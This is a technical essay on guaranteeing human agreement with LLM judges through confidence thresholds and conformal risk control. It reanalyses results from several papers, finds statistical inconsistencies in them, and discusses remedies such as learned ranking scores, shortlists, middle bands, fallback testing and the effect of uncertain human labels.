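Another difference is that splits in which the method accepts nothing satisfy the theorem, since no accepted verdict can be wrong, but Jung and colleagues seem to count them as failures. With Mistral-7B, one of their simpler methods has 0.0% coverage and a 0.0% success rate. If they do count these splits as failures, a confidence score that ranks verdicts poorly can have a low success rate even when the guarantee holds.

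The success rate can also make a method look better than it is. If people agree with 95% of a judge's verdicts and the target is 85%, almost any threshold rule will succeed, including one with no guarantee. With 1,000 splits, a success rate of 90% has a sampling error of only about one percentage point, but the splits all reuse the same items, so this precision doesn't carry over to a new dataset.

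### Success rates near 90%

Jung and colleagues tested their three-judge cascade on TL;DR, on their ChatArena set of 5,200 Chatbot Arena items, and on Auto-J, a small benchmark for judge models that also allows ties. They used 500 calibration items for each of the first two datasets and 392 for Auto-J. They compared the cascade with GPT-4-turbo alone under two simpler rules. One sets the threshold equal to the target agreement, as if the scores were perfectly calibrated. The other takes the lowest threshold at which the observed disagreement rate is below α, without computing an upper bound on the true rate. Each cell gives the success rate, with coverage in brackets.

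| Dataset and target agreement | Threshold set to the target | Observed rate below α | Cascade with upper bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, 90% | 42.0% (89.6%) | 47.5% (57.7%) | 90.8% (55.7%) |
| ChatArena, 85% | 0.1% (95.2%) | 54.4% (60.9%) | 91.0% (63.2%) |
| Auto-J, 80% | 2.4% (72.0%) | 56.5% (42.9%) | 90.2% (42.6%) |

The success rates in the middle column are close to the roughly 50% that theory predicts, since without a safety margin the test rate is about as likely to be above α as below it. The upper bound adds that margin. With it, the cascade covers almost as much of TL;DR and Auto-J as GPT-4-turbo does under the middle rule, and slightly more of ChatArena.

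Setting the confidence threshold equal to the target agreement rate works badly because the confidence scores are too high. On ChatArena, 95.2% of GPT-4-turbo's verdicts pass a threshold of 0.85, but people agree with only about 78% of all its verdicts. Even if people disagreed with every rejected verdict, they would agree with only about 82% of the rest, short of the 85% target.

The same calculation casts doubt on the 42.0% for TL;DR. Jung and colleagues found in their comparison of confidence scores that people agreed with at most 78.8% of GPT-4-turbo's verdicts on this dataset. A rule that keeps 89.6% of such verdicts can average at most 88% agreement, which makes it hard to reach 90% in 42% of splits. Either the two experiments used items of different difficulty or one of the figures is wrong.

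Two other results for ChatArena, with a target of 80%, are also hard to reconcile. GPT-4 without abstention had an average agreement of 77.8% and still reached 80% in 13.9% of splits. Under a normal approximation, agreement must then have had a standard deviation of about 2 points across splits, which suggests test sets of about 400 items. (If the test sets had contained all 4,700 items left after calibration, the standard deviation would have been 0.2 points and GPT-4 would practically never have reached 80%.)

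In the same comparison, a cascade accepted 77.6% of the items, with an average agreement of 80.2% and a success rate of 90.5%. With about 310 accepted test items, chance alone should make agreement vary across splits with a standard deviation of about 2.3 points. An average 0.2 points above the 80% target should therefore produce a success rate not far above 50%. A rate of 90.5% would be possible only if agreement in the failed splits averaged around 50% or less. The success rates in Jung and colleagues' paper agree with the theorem, but the average agreement it reports is lower than a method with such success rates should have.

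### Lower success rates for the same method

Jin and colleagues repeated the experiment with newer judges and a target of 85%, again with 500 calibration items. One cascade goes from Llama-3-8B to Qwen2.5-72B to GPT-OSS-120B, and the other goes from Mistral-7B to Llama-3-70B to GPT-OSS-120B. Here are the success rates for two unmodified confidence scores, with coverage in brackets.

| First judge and score | AlpacaEval | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | TL;DR |
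|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, token probability | 86.9% (37.6%) | 0.0% (58.6%) | 87.1% (56.2%) | 74.9% (43.8%) |
| Llama-3-8B, Simulated Annotators | 90.8% (34.1%) | 46.9% (31.0%) | 90.2% (51.8%) | 73.6% (45.8%) |
| Mistral-7B, token probability | 64.7% (54.5%) | 0.0% (72.3%) | 72.3% (83.6%) | 59.6% (55.4%) |
| Mistral-7B, Simulated Annotators | 72.8% (52.6%) | 37.0% (42.5%) | 74.0% (84.8%) | 59.0% (58.9%) |

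On HH-RLHF, the threshold search with token probability accepted more than half of the items and missed the target in all 1,000 splits. With Simulated Annotators, it missed the target in fewer splits, but still more than half.

Jin and colleagues also include the rule that sets the threshold equal to the target. They describe it as using GPT-4 alone, so the choice of cascade shouldn't affect it. But its coverage on TL;DR is 71.2% when compared with one cascade and 82.6% when compared with the other, and its coverage also differs on the other three datasets, so the calculation apparently doesn't match the description.

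Li and colleagues tested single judges that pick the best of ten answers, with a target of 81%. They split about 3,000 items into equal halves, so even a valid method might succeed only 82% of the time. In their main comparison, the unmodified method's success rate ranged from 47.6% (Llama-3-8B on Chatbot Arena) to 79.3% (GPT-OSS-120B on HH-RLHF). Mistral-7B had the lowest rate overall, 46.8% on Chatbot Arena. These figures cover four scores computed from the same simulated annotators, some based on the winning answer's own score and others on its lead over the runner-up.

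They also varied the number of answers for Qwen2.5-72B on TL;DR. The success rate fell from 82% with five answers to 50% with twenty, which they attribute to the loss of monotonicity. The 82% doesn't need that explanation, because a valid test would be expected to achieve that rate when the data is split into equal halves.

### What a bad order can and cannot do

The top-down threshold search is valid for any order of the scores, so a bad order should lead to low coverage or empty splits rather than to a method that accepts many verdicts and regularly misses its target.

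When the two halves are equal in size, swapping the calibration and test sets gives another possible split, and at most one of the two splits can fail in this way. For example, the search might stop at a threshold of 0.60 on half A and 0.50 on half B. If A is the calibration set, the method applies 0.60 to B. This split succeeds because the search on B passed 0.60 on its way down to 0.50, so the disagreement rate in B at 0.60 is below α. If B is the calibration set, the method applies 0.50 to A and may fail.

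At most one of the two mirror-image splits can accept verdicts and miss the target. Since both are equally likely, on average at most half of all splits can fail this way. This bound holds for any judge, dataset and order of scores, as long as the list of thresholds is fixed beforehand. The normal approximation suggests a much lower failure rate, about 18%.

Li and colleagues' results for single judges can be compared with this limit. For Llama-3-8B on TL;DR with Simulated Annotators, coverage was 26% with a standard deviation of 3.2 points. At most about 1.6% of the splits can have been empty, because more splits with zero coverage would have made the standard deviation larger. At least 48% of the splits should therefore have reached the target. The reported success rate of 53.8% is consistent with this, but the reported average agreement is not, as the next calculation shows.

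In Jin and colleagues' results for HH-RLHF, a coverage of 58.6% means that at least 58.6% of the splits accepted something, and all of those missed the target. With equal halves and a single judge, at most 50% of splits could fail this way. If the test set is much larger than the calibration set, its agreement rate is close to the true one, and the theorem limits such failures to about 10%. The mirror-image argument behind the 50% limit doesn't cover the later judges in a cascade, because the items they see depend on the first judge's threshold. But every judge in the cascade has to pass its own test on the calibration items, so the accepted calibration items always have more than 85% agreement. If items are assigned to the two sets at random, it would be very strange for agreement on the accepted test items to fall below 85% every time.

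The other 14 results in the table are less clear. For example, the 46.9% for Simulated Annotators on HH-RLHF could have occurred if 53.1% of the splits accepted nothing and the rest accepted 66% of their items on average. Jin and colleagues don't report how coverage varies between splits, which would show whether this happened.

The paper's measurements also give little reason to attribute that result to poor ranking by the confidence scores. With Simulated Annotators, both Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-72B had a lower item ranking loss on HH-RLHF than on AlpacaEval, which means their scores separated good verdicts from bad ones better on HH-RLHF. Yet the cascade that uses both judges succeeded in 46.9% of splits on HH-RLHF, compared with 90.8% on AlpacaEval.

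### Averages that contradict the success rates

Li and colleagues report the mean and standard deviation of agreement over the 1,000 splits as well as the success rate. Cantelli's inequality limits how these can fit together. If a set of numbers has standard deviation s, the share that lies at least d above the mean is at most

$$\frac{s^2}{s^2 + d^2}$$

and the same limit applies to the share at least d below the mean. The inequality makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution.

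For Llama-3-8B on TL;DR, mean agreement was 77%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. The target of 81% is 4 points higher, so at most 5.29/(5.29 + 16), or about 25%, of the splits can have reached it. Rounding could raise this limit to 31%, if the unrounded mean was 77.5% and the unrounded standard deviation was 2.35 points. Li and colleagues report a success rate of 53.8%, which is above both limits.

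The table lists this case and four others, with limits that allow for rounding in the same way. The margin score is one of the scores based on the winning answer's lead over the runner-up.

| Judge, dataset and score | Agreement, mean ± standard deviation | Reported success | Success allowed by the mean and spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, TL;DR, Simulated Annotators | 77% ± 2.3 | 53.8% | at most 31% |
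| Llama-3-8B, Chatbot Arena, Simulated Annotators | 74% ± 2.5 | 47.6% | at most 14% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, Chatbot Arena, Simulated Annotators | 78% ± 2.1 | 56.8% | at most 43% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, TL;DR, margin score | 85% ± 1.5 | 76.4% | at least 83% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, HH-RLHF, margin score | 86% ± 1.3 | 79.3% | at least 91% |

The paper has 96 such results for the unmodified method, covering six judges, four datasets and four scores. Of these, 25 violate the inequality even after allowing for rounding. The success rate is too high for the reported mean and standard deviation in 21 of the 25, and too low in the other 4, which are all for GPT-OSS-120B.

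The means also can't come from a top-down search on random halves, even if the reported success rate is ignored. For Llama-3-8B on TL;DR, by the mirror-image argument, at least 48% of the splits must reach the target, but the mean and standard deviation allow at most 31%.

### Possible explanations

The problem may come from where the search starts. In Li and colleagues' pseudocode for the unmodified method, the search begins at 0.99 and the threshold is initially set to minus infinity. If the first test fails, the search ends and the threshold stays at minus infinity, so the method accepts everything. With ten answers, few or no items may score 0.99, which would make this outcome common.

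But the results don't look like that. Llama-3-8B agrees with people on only 36% of all TL;DR items, so if even 1% of the splits had accepted everything, the standard deviation of agreement would have been about 4 points instead of 2.3. The program that Li and colleagues ran must therefore differ from the printed version or start lower. The same fault could have affected Jin and colleagues' experiments, since Gaojie Jin co-wrote both papers. The fault would produce splits with high coverage that miss the target, as on HH-RLHF, but there is no direct evidence that it affected those experiments.

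The program might also take the lowest threshold that passes even if higher thresholds fail, which would make the method too optimistic. This probably isn't enough to explain Li and colleagues' averages. On TL;DR, Llama-3-8B accepts about 390 calibration items, and agreement on them must be about 84% to pass at a target of 81%. Agreement on the accepted test items averaged 77%. That 7-point gap is more than three standard errors of the calibration rate, which is a lot to result from choosing among thresholds that share most of their items.

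Average agreement also ranges from 74% to 86% across judges, datasets and scores, although the target is always 81%. Weak judges tend to fall below the target and strong ones to exceed it. This would happen if the thresholds weren't fitted to each judge's own calibration data, for example if the program used one threshold for several judges.

Reusing calibration labels in cascades could contribute to the failures in Jin and colleagues' experiments, but its effect is limited and unlikely to reduce a success rate from 90% to zero. Reuse can't explain Li and colleagues' results for single judges. Their cascades of unmodified judges had low success rates on TL;DR, between 63.5% and 68.3%, compared with 72.6% for Qwen2.5-72B alone, even though a cascade should be more cautious than a single judge. Each judge in a cascade gets only a share of the error level.

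The mean, the standard deviation and the success rate are supposed to describe the same 1,000 numbers, so no search rule can explain why they violate Cantelli's inequality. At least one of them must be wrong or come from different splits. The standard deviations are about the right size for the number of accepted test items. For 390 items with 77% agreement, chance alone would give a standard deviation of 2.1 points, close to the reported 2.3. An error in the means or the success rates is therefore more likely.

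The next step would be to check the code. Jin and colleagues name a public repository, but in *MACR*, Alexkael describes it only as the code for the paper and does not document the starting threshold, the search rule or how empty splits are handled. A file listing the threshold, the number of accepted items and the agreement rate for each split would be enough to distinguish most of these explanations.

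## Methods that try to restore the ordering

Jin et al. and Li et al. measured those success rates to show that their methods raise them. Both groups change the confidence score and then repeat the threshold search, so their papers can be read as intervention studies. If bad ordering is the problem, the search should reach the target in more splits or accept more verdicts when the score is better ordered. Simpler remedies keep the judge's score and change which verdicts the evaluator accepts or how she tests the thresholds.

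### Training a network to rank verdicts

Simulated Annotators averages the judge's probabilities over five prompts. Jin and colleagues (ICML 2026) collect many more probabilities and train a small neural network to combine them. They take five labelled examples from each of five annotators and build a prompt from every non-empty subset of each annotator's examples. That gives 31 prompts per annotator, or 155 in total if no two annotators contribute the same one. The judge runs once with each prompt, and the 155 probabilities it gives the first answer form the item's feature vector.

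Averaging this vector would discard information about how the judge's probabilities vary across prompts. On one item, the judge might give the first answer a probability of about 0.70 whatever the prompt. On another, it might give 0.95 with one example in the prompt and 0.45 with five. The two averages could be equal, but the network can learn from the full vector which pattern goes with human disagreement.

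The network has three hidden layers, of 64, 32 and 16 units, and its output is a confidence score between 0 and 1. For each dataset, Jin and colleagues use about 3,000 extra examples and form 5,000 random training pairs, each with one item on which the judge agreed with people and one on which it disagreed. They want the agreed item to score higher by at least a margin γ, so the loss for a pair is

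$$\ell_\gamma = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } C(\text{agreed}) < C(\text{disagreed}) + \gamma \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where C is the network's score. If γ is 0.05, scores of 0.80 and 0.77 count as an error even though they are in the right order. Training uses a smooth version of this loss.

To choose the margin, they derive a PAC-Bayesian bound, which limits a model's error on new data by its error on the training data plus a penalty for complexity. In short form,

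$$\text{expected ranking loss} \;\leq\; \text{margin loss on the training pairs} + O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{\Phi + \ln(3m_p/\delta')}{\gamma^2 (m_p - 1)}}\right)$$

where m_p is the number of training pairs, Φ grows with the network's size and weights, and δ′ is the probability that the bound fails. A larger γ shrinks the penalty but raises the margin loss, because fewer pairs are that far apart. Jin and colleagues therefore alternate. They update the network with γ fixed, then pick the γ that minimises the margin loss plus a small multiple of the weights' size divided by γ. With Mistral-7B as the judge, γ grew from 0.011 to 0.063 over 30 rounds on Chatbot Arena. On HH-RLHF, where the network separates the two kinds of item less well, it only reached 0.025.

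The bound applies to the share of misranked pairs among new items. It does not imply that r(c) or R(λ) never rises with confidence, and any guarantee about accepted verdicts still has to come from the calibration test. The score with the lowest possible ranking loss satisfies the monotonicity assumption, because it orders items by their true probability of agreement. But a score can move closer to that ideal and still misorder the most confident items, because few of the pairs lie among them.

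The bound is also too loose to be informative about these networks. With the constants in the paper's proof and 5,000 pairs, the penalty is above 30 for any network that separates even one pair by the margin, but the bounded quantity is a share of pairs, which can't exceed 1. The bound is useful only as a guide to what training should minimise.

### What the learned score changed

The learned score had the lowest item ranking loss for all five judges on all four datasets. The table gives the figures for Qwen2.5-72B. The middle column is for a network trained on the same pairs without a margin.

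| Dataset | Simulated Annotators | Learned, no margin | Learned, adaptive margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | 0.392 | 0.337 | 0.271 |
| HH-RLHF | 0.368 | 0.348 | 0.281 |
| Chatbot Arena | 0.247 | 0.244 | 0.208 |
| TL;DR | 0.361 | 0.338 | 0.279 |

On AlpacaEval, slightly less than half of the improvement came from training alone, and the rest came from the margin. AUROC rose from 0.610 to 0.706, a somewhat smaller change than the fall in ranking loss. Ties could explain the difference, because the loss counts them as correct.

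Jin and colleagues then ran the threshold search with the learned score in the same two cascades, setting the target agreement at 85%. Each cell gives the success rate, with coverage in brackets.

| First judge and dataset | Simulated Annotators | Learned score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, AlpacaEval | 90.8% (34.1%) | 94.8% (38.4%) |
| Llama-3-8B, HH-RLHF | 46.9% (31.0%) | 51.6% (36.9%) |
| Llama-3-8B, Chatbot Arena | 90.2% (51.8%) | 92.7% (56.4%) |
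| Llama-3-8B, TL;DR | 73.6% (45.8%) | 79.2% (47.6%) |
| Mistral-7B, AlpacaEval | 72.8% (52.6%) | 82.1% (54.5%) |
| Mistral-7B, HH-RLHF | 37.0% (42.5%) | 42.8% (47.2%) |
| Mistral-7B, Chatbot Arena | 74.0% (84.8%) | 77.9% (85.2%) |
| Mistral-7B, TL;DR | 59.0% (58.9%) | 64.3% (58.9%) |

With the learned score, the success rate rose in all eight cases, by at most 9.3 points, without any loss of coverage. Only two cases reached 90%, and both had already done so with Simulated Annotators. The success rate on HH-RLHF stayed near one half.

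A lower ranking loss did not always come with a higher success rate. On HH-RLHF, the network trained without a margin had a lower ranking loss than Simulated Annotators for both Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-72B, but the cascade that uses these judges succeeded in 37.9% of splits with the network and 46.9% with Simulated Annotators. Jin and colleagues show an improvement in monotonicity in one plot, for Llama-3-8B on Chatbot Arena. In that plot, the agreement rate above each threshold rises steadily as the threshold increases for the learned score, but not for Simulated Annotators.

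The 3,000 extra examples need human labels, because the training pairs depend on whether the judge agreed with people. At the rates quoted at the start, labeling them takes about 150 hours and costs about $5,300 for each dataset. Running the judge also costs more, because each item needs up to 155 runs instead of five.

An evaluator could instead add those labels to her calibration set. Suppose a threshold accepts 40% of items and the target risk is 15%. With 500 calibration items, it accepts 200 and passes with at most 23 disagreements, or 11.5%. With 3,500 items, it accepts 1,400 and passes with at most 192, or 13.7%. The extra labels would therefore let her use a lower threshold with the old score. Jin and colleagues didn't make this comparison, so it is unclear how much of the gain in coverage comes from the network.

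### Narrowing ten answers to a shortlist

Li and colleagues address the case where a judge picks the best of many answers. They first cut the list to a few likely candidates, then decide whether the judge's top choice is far enough ahead. Their method reuses the five runs of Simulated Annotators, so it needs no training and no further runs of the judge.

Suppose an evaluator uses conformal prediction to build a shortlist that misses the answer people prefer at most 10% of the time (α = 0.10). She has 1,500 calibration items with ten answers each. For every item, she ranks the answers by their mean probability and records the rank of the one people preferred. That answer ranks first on 780 items, second on 360, third on 225 and lower on 135. She then takes the 1,351st smallest of these ranks, where 1,351 is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up. That rank is 3, so her shortlist is the top three answers.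 The preferred answer's rank on a new item is equally likely to take any position among the calibration ranks, so the shortlist contains that answer with a probability of at least 90%.

On a new item, the judge gives answer A a mean probability of 0.52, B 0.11 and C 0.09, and the other seven answers split the rest. The shortlist is A, B and C. The verdict is A, with a margin of 0.41 over the runner-up. On another item, the top three answers have mean probabilities of 0.31, 0.27 and 0.14, so the margin is only 0.04.

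She sets the margin threshold with the usual top-down search, but only on the 1,365 calibration items whose preferred answer is on the shortlist. The target risk for this step is ε = 0.10. Suppose 560 of these items have a margin of at least 0.15 and the judge is wrong on 42 of them. The upper bound on the risk is then about 9%, which is below the target, so the threshold of 0.15 passes. If it is the lowest threshold that passes, she accepts A on the first new item and abstains on the second.

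For an accepted verdict to match the human choice, the preferred answer has to be on the shortlist and the judge has to pick it from there. Li and colleagues combine the two limits into a guarantee that agreement among accepted verdicts is at least

$$(1 - \varepsilon)(1 - \alpha) = 0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81$$

with probability at least 1 − δ over the calibration sample.

To compute their default score, the KL margin, they rescale each run's probabilities so that the shortlisted answers add up to 1. An answer's score is the sum of its probabilities in the runs that vote for it, divided by the number of runs and by a measure of spread. As printed, the formula can give a larger margin to an item on which the judge is less certain, because the measure of spread includes the variance between the answers' average probabilities, which is larger when the judge strongly prefers one answer. If all five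 runs give three answers 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, the margin is 2.1. If all five give the much less certain 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20, it is 4.0. Real runs differ from each other, which also affects the divisor, and the program may not match the printed formula.

### The assumption applies to shortlist misses instead

The margin test covers only items where the answer people prefer is on the shortlist. In the example, the other 135 calibration items are misses, where the judge is wrong whichever shortlisted answer it picks. If 30 of them have a margin of at least 0.15, the evaluator would accept 590 calibration verdicts, of which 518 (88%) agree with people. If 120 of them do, she would accept 680, of which only 76% agree with people, below the promised 81%. Misses could have large margins if the judge has a strong bias, for example if it confidently puts a long answer first when people prefer a short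 one that missed the shortlist.

Li and colleagues rule this out by assuming that misses do not become more frequent as the margin threshold rises, which is the monotonicity assumption applied to a different error. They state that the combined guarantee depends on this assumption. In this respect their guarantee is weaker than the one it is meant to repair, because a top-down search over preset thresholds is valid for any order of the scores.

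The evaluator can avoid the assumption because she knows which calibration items are misses. She can count them as disagreements and test all accepted items against a target risk of 19%. If 120 misses were above the threshold, she would find 162 disagreements among 680 verdicts, or 24%, and reject the threshold.

Li and colleagues checked the assumption by estimating the share of misses among items above each of five margin thresholds, in six combinations of judge, dataset and number of answers.

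| Margin threshold | Llama-3-8B, TL;DR, 5 answers | Llama-3-8B, Chatbot Arena, 10 answers | Qwen2.5-72B, TL;DR, 10 answers | GPT-OSS-120B, TL;DR, 10 answers | GPT-OSS-120B, Chatbot Arena, 10 answers | GPT-OSS-120B, HH-RLHF, 10 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 9.6% | 9.9% | 8.4% | 7.1% | 8.2% | 6.5% |
| 0.2 | 5.8% | 6.5% | 5.2% | 4.3% | 5.0% | 3.9% |
| 0.4 | 3.1% | 3.7% | 2.9% | 2.2% | 2.7% | 1.9% |
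| 0.6 | 1.5% | 1.7% | 1.3% | 0.9% | 1.1% | 0.8% |
| 0.8 | 0.6% | 0.7% | 0.5% | 0.3% | 0.4% | 0.3% |

The share falls at every step, by far more than chance could explain. None of the six combinations has 20 answers, the number at which Li and colleagues found the most disorder with a single stage.

The proof also has a smaller gap. Conformal prediction limits shortlist misses to 10% only on average over calibration sets, so a particular set can produce a shortlist that misses more often. The combined guarantee assumes the limit holds for every set. This matters most when the miss rate is already close to the limit, as with Llama-3-8B's 9.9%.

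### Results with and without the shortlist

The two-stage method had a curve ranking loss of at most 0.08 in every setting, compared with up to 0.47 for direct selection, but these losses measure different things. The shortlisting stage counts the judge as right if the preferred answer is anywhere on the list, which is a much easier task. The second stage excludes items whose shortlist missed the preferred answer, but an evaluator can't identify those items among new ones. It also uses the KL margin, whereas direct selection uses the top answer's mean probability. Neither stage's loss measures the threshold risk R(λ) of the verdicts the evaluator would accept.

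The success rates do apply to those verdicts. The table gives them for ten answers, a target agreement of 81% and the KL margin, again with coverage in brackets.

| Judge and dataset | Without shortlist | With shortlist |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, TL;DR | 63.1% (35%) | 95.1% (45%) |
| Qwen2.5-72B, TL;DR | 72.6% (50%) | 95.8% (64%) |
| GPT-OSS-120B, TL;DR | 76.4% (56%) | 96.8% (70%) |
| Llama-3-8B, Chatbot Arena | 57.8% (30%) | 93.7% (40%) |
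| Qwen2.5-72B, Chatbot Arena | 67.4% (44%) | 94.6% (58%) |
| GPT-OSS-120B, Chatbot Arena | 71.7% (50%) | 95.4% (64%) |

Across the four datasets and three scoring rules, the two-stage method succeeded in 90.4% to 97.1% of splits for these judges, with coverage between 34% and 72%. On TL;DR, cascades of two-stage judges succeeded in 91.4% to 94.2% of splits and accepted 74% to 81% of items.

Li and colleagues attribute the improvement to the shortlist, but their results contradict this when the score is the plain difference in mean probability. With that score, the shortlist changes neither the verdict nor the margin on any item, because the two most probable answers overall are also the two most probable on the shortlist. The methods with and without a shortlist therefore accept items in the same order and can differ only in where they stop. On any test set, accepting more items in that order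 cannot reduce the number of disagreements.

For Llama-3-8B on TL;DR, the shortlist supposedly raised coverage from 31% to 39% and agreement from 78% to 84%. That implies 6.8 accepted errors per 100 test items without the shortlist and 6.2 with it, even though the judge accepted eight more items. Accepted errors fall while coverage rises in all 24 combinations of judge and dataset. It is hard to see how the printed algorithms could produce these averages from the same data. More than a third of the 72 two-stage results also violate Cantelli's inequality, as do some of the baseline results. The shortlist may still help with other scores, but these success rates are not good evidence that it does.

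### Merging scores that are out of order

An evaluator who suspects a reversal can try remedies that keep the judge's own score and need fewer resources. The table applies several to the four-band example, where the risk is 6% between 0.9 and 0.97 but 16% above 0.97. It shows the coverage each can certify from 1,000 calibration items with δ = 0.1.

| Procedure | Coverage at α = 0.15 | Coverage at α = 0.10 |
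|---|---|---|
| Start at 0.97, stop at the first failure | 0% | 0% |
| Merge the top two bands, then search | 70% | 0% |
| Start at 0.9, stop at the first failure | 70% | 0% |
| Start at 0.97, stop at the second failure | 70% | 0% |
| Reject everything from 0.97 up, then search | 55% | 25% |

Isotonic regression merges the top two bands here, so the first threshold the evaluator can test is 0.9. She has to fit the regression on labelled data outside the calibration set, or the calibration labels would determine which thresholds she tests. The regression can't separate good verdicts from bad ones within a merged band. Starting at 0.9 gives the same result without any fitting.

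Researchers mostly use isotonic regression to correct the scale of a score. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) applied it to the stated confidence of three models on seven datasets and reduced the expected calibration error in 19 of 21 cases, in one case from 0.380 to 0.014. The models were answering questions, not judging other models' answers. *Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification* (2026) also recalibrates stated confidence this way, using 500 labelled tickets for each prompted model. It notes that calibration error does not measure whether correct predictions rank above errors, so it measures selection separately and adds all items with the same score together.

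Trials on judge models also emphasize the scale of scores. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026), a jury of language models graded diagnoses more strictly than expert panels did. Isotonic regression on 330 expert scores removed the average difference and reduced the gap between the best and worst diagnostic models from 29% to 13%. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) found that isotonic regression overfits on panels of judges when their combined scores take only a few distinct values. It suggests falling back on Platt scaling, which fits a smooth increasing curve to the scores and so preserves their order.

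### Correcting for a known bias

To separate verdicts within a band, the evaluator needs information that the score doesn't contain. Suppose 40 of the 150 verdicts above 0.97 favour a much longer answer, and 20 of the band's 24 disagreements are among those 40. The other 110 verdicts include only 4 disagreements, a risk of 3.6%. With a score that takes length into account, the evaluator can accept those 110 and reject the 40, which merging bands could not achieve.

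*Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) takes a similar approach for judges that grade single answers. On a sample with trusted labels, it fits a smooth function of the judge's score and the answer's length, converts the result to ranks, and then applies isotonic regression. Including length improved ranking accuracy in its experiments. The method should need fewer labels than a network with 155 inputs, but it corrects only biases the evaluator already knows about.

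Correcting for position bias requires no labels. Badshah and colleagues averaged the judge's probabilities over both orders of the answers and compared this score with a cruder one that only checks whether the verdict stays the same when the order is swapped. Both scores require two runs per item. The averaged score had a higher AUROC for every judge and dataset in their main comparison, so the size of the change in probability carries information that the verdicts alone do not.

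### Accepting a middle band

If the most confident verdicts disagree with humans too often, the evaluator can reject them. In the four-band example, the 250 verdicts between 0.9 and 0.97 have an upper bound of 8.4% on disagreement, so they pass at a target of 10%, while no plain threshold does. At a target of 15%, she can widen the band down to 0.7 and accept 550 verdicts, but rejecting the top 150 gives her less coverage than keeping them would.

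The guarantee carries over, because the argument for a preset sequence works for any list of acceptance rules fixed beforehand, not just thresholds. But she has to choose the upper limit on separate labelled data, and a small pilot sample can easily show a reversal by chance. If she then rejects the top band, she discards her best verdicts. The limit also applies to only one judge and one prompt, since changing either can change where the overconfident errors lie. No trial of this rule on judge models seems to have been published, though it would need only existing data.

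### Continuing after a failed test

The search can also continue past some failures if the evaluator uses a stricter test from the start. *The Control of the False Discovery Rate in Fixed Sequence Multiple Testing* (2016) describes procedures that stop at the k-th failure instead of the first, and credits Hommel and Kropf (2005) with using the idea to limit the probability of any false positive.

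A search over thresholds that allows one failure tests each threshold at level δ/2 and stops at the second failure. It can choose an unsafe threshold only if at least one of the first two unsafe thresholds on the list passes, and the probability of this is at most δ/2 + δ/2 = δ. In the four-band example with α = 0.15, the threshold 0.97 fails, 0.9 and 0.7 pass, and 0.5 is the second failure, so she can use 0.7. The list should be coarse near the top, since the search could fail twice on a fine grid before it gets past the bad band.

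The 2016 paper controls a different quantity, the expected share of false positives among all the tests that pass. That isn't enough here, because a search could always pass ten thresholds of which only the lowest was unsafe. The share of false positives would be 10%, but an evaluator who wanted the most coverage would choose the lowest threshold, and so use the unsafe one every time.

*Graphical approaches for the control of generalised error rates* (2020) discusses the fallback procedure, which Wiens proposed in 2003. It allows any number of failures. The evaluator divides δ among the thresholds beforehand. When a threshold passes, she adds the level it was tested at to the next threshold's share. When one fails, she tests the next at its own share alone. With four equal shares of 0.025 and α = 0.15, the threshold 0.97 fails, 0.9 passes at 0.025, and 0.7 passes at 0.05. With twenty thresholds,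 she would still reach 0.7 if the items are spread evenly within each band, whereas the Bonferroni correction allows at most seven thresholds. However, each share is small, so the first pass after a failure needs strong evidence.

These procedures protect the guarantee that holds with probability 1 − δ. For guarantees that hold on average over calibration sets, such as the one Badshah and colleagues claim, recent work replaces monotonicity with stability. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) splits the proof of conformal risk control into two steps, in which monotonicity makes the choice of threshold stable and stability keeps the risk within the target. The choice is stable if a threshold chosen without the new item does about as well on that item as one chosen with it. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) also drops monotonicity and bounds how far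 the expected loss can exceed the target.

An evaluator could therefore keep a rule like the one in *SCOPE* if she added an allowance for instability. The allowance would be small when the risk crosses the target steeply at one threshold and large when the score barely separates good verdicts from bad ones.

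## When the human label is uncertain or wrong

A judge model may disagree with a human label because people differ about the item or because the labeller made a mistake. Either can change the measured risk of disagreement at high confidence, and so whether risk appears to fall as confidence rises.

### One rater, five raters or everyone

Suppose 60% of people prefer answer A and the rest prefer B. A judge that always picks A disagrees with a randomly chosen person 40% of the time, and picking B would raise the rate to 60%. The judge can be fully justified in its confidence that most people prefer A and still have a 40% risk of disagreement.

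The risk depends on how many people supply the label. Each row of the table gives the share of the population that agrees with the judge's verdict, and the other columns give the probability that the label differs from that verdict.

| People who agree with the verdict | One rater | Majority of three | Majority of five | Majority of everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 2.8% | 0.9% | 0% |
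| 60% | 40% | 35.2% | 31.7% | 0% |
| 40% | 60% | 64.8% | 68.3% | 100% |

On an item that splits people 60 to 40, the majority vote of five raters is only a little more reliable than one rater's label, because a small group's majority often differs by chance from that of the population. If most people reject the model's verdict, adding raters increases the measured risk of disagreement.

Changing the label can therefore reverse the order of two confidence bands. Suppose that in one band the judge always sides with the majority, but only 70% of people agree with each verdict. In the other band, 95% of people agree with four out of five verdicts, and only 5% agree with the fifth, a clear mistake.

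| Band | One rater | Majority of three | Majority of five | Majority of everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contested items | 30% | 21.6% | 16.3% | 0% |
| Clear items, some clear mistakes | 23% | 20.4% | 20.1% | 20% |

If these are the top two bands and the contested items have the higher confidence, both r(c) and R(λ) violate monotonicity with labels from one rater but not with labels from five. If the clear items have the higher confidence, the violation appears only with five or more raters. The judge's verdicts and scores are the same in every column.

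### What human annotators agreed on

Jung and colleagues checked whether their cascade abstains on the items that divide people. They had three to five annotators choose the better response to each of 600 ChatArena items. The 21 annotators came from Prolific, a platform for paid study participants, and had scored above 80% on a ten-item qualification test. With the target at 90%, the share of annotators who chose the majority response averaged 0.815 on items the cascade abstained from and 0.902 on items it accepted, a difference far too large to be chance.

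Both averages look high partly because at least two of any three annotators must agree on a two-way choice. Three people choosing at random would average 0.75. If every item had exactly three annotators, the annotators would have split two to one on more than half of the abstained items and on 29% of the accepted ones.

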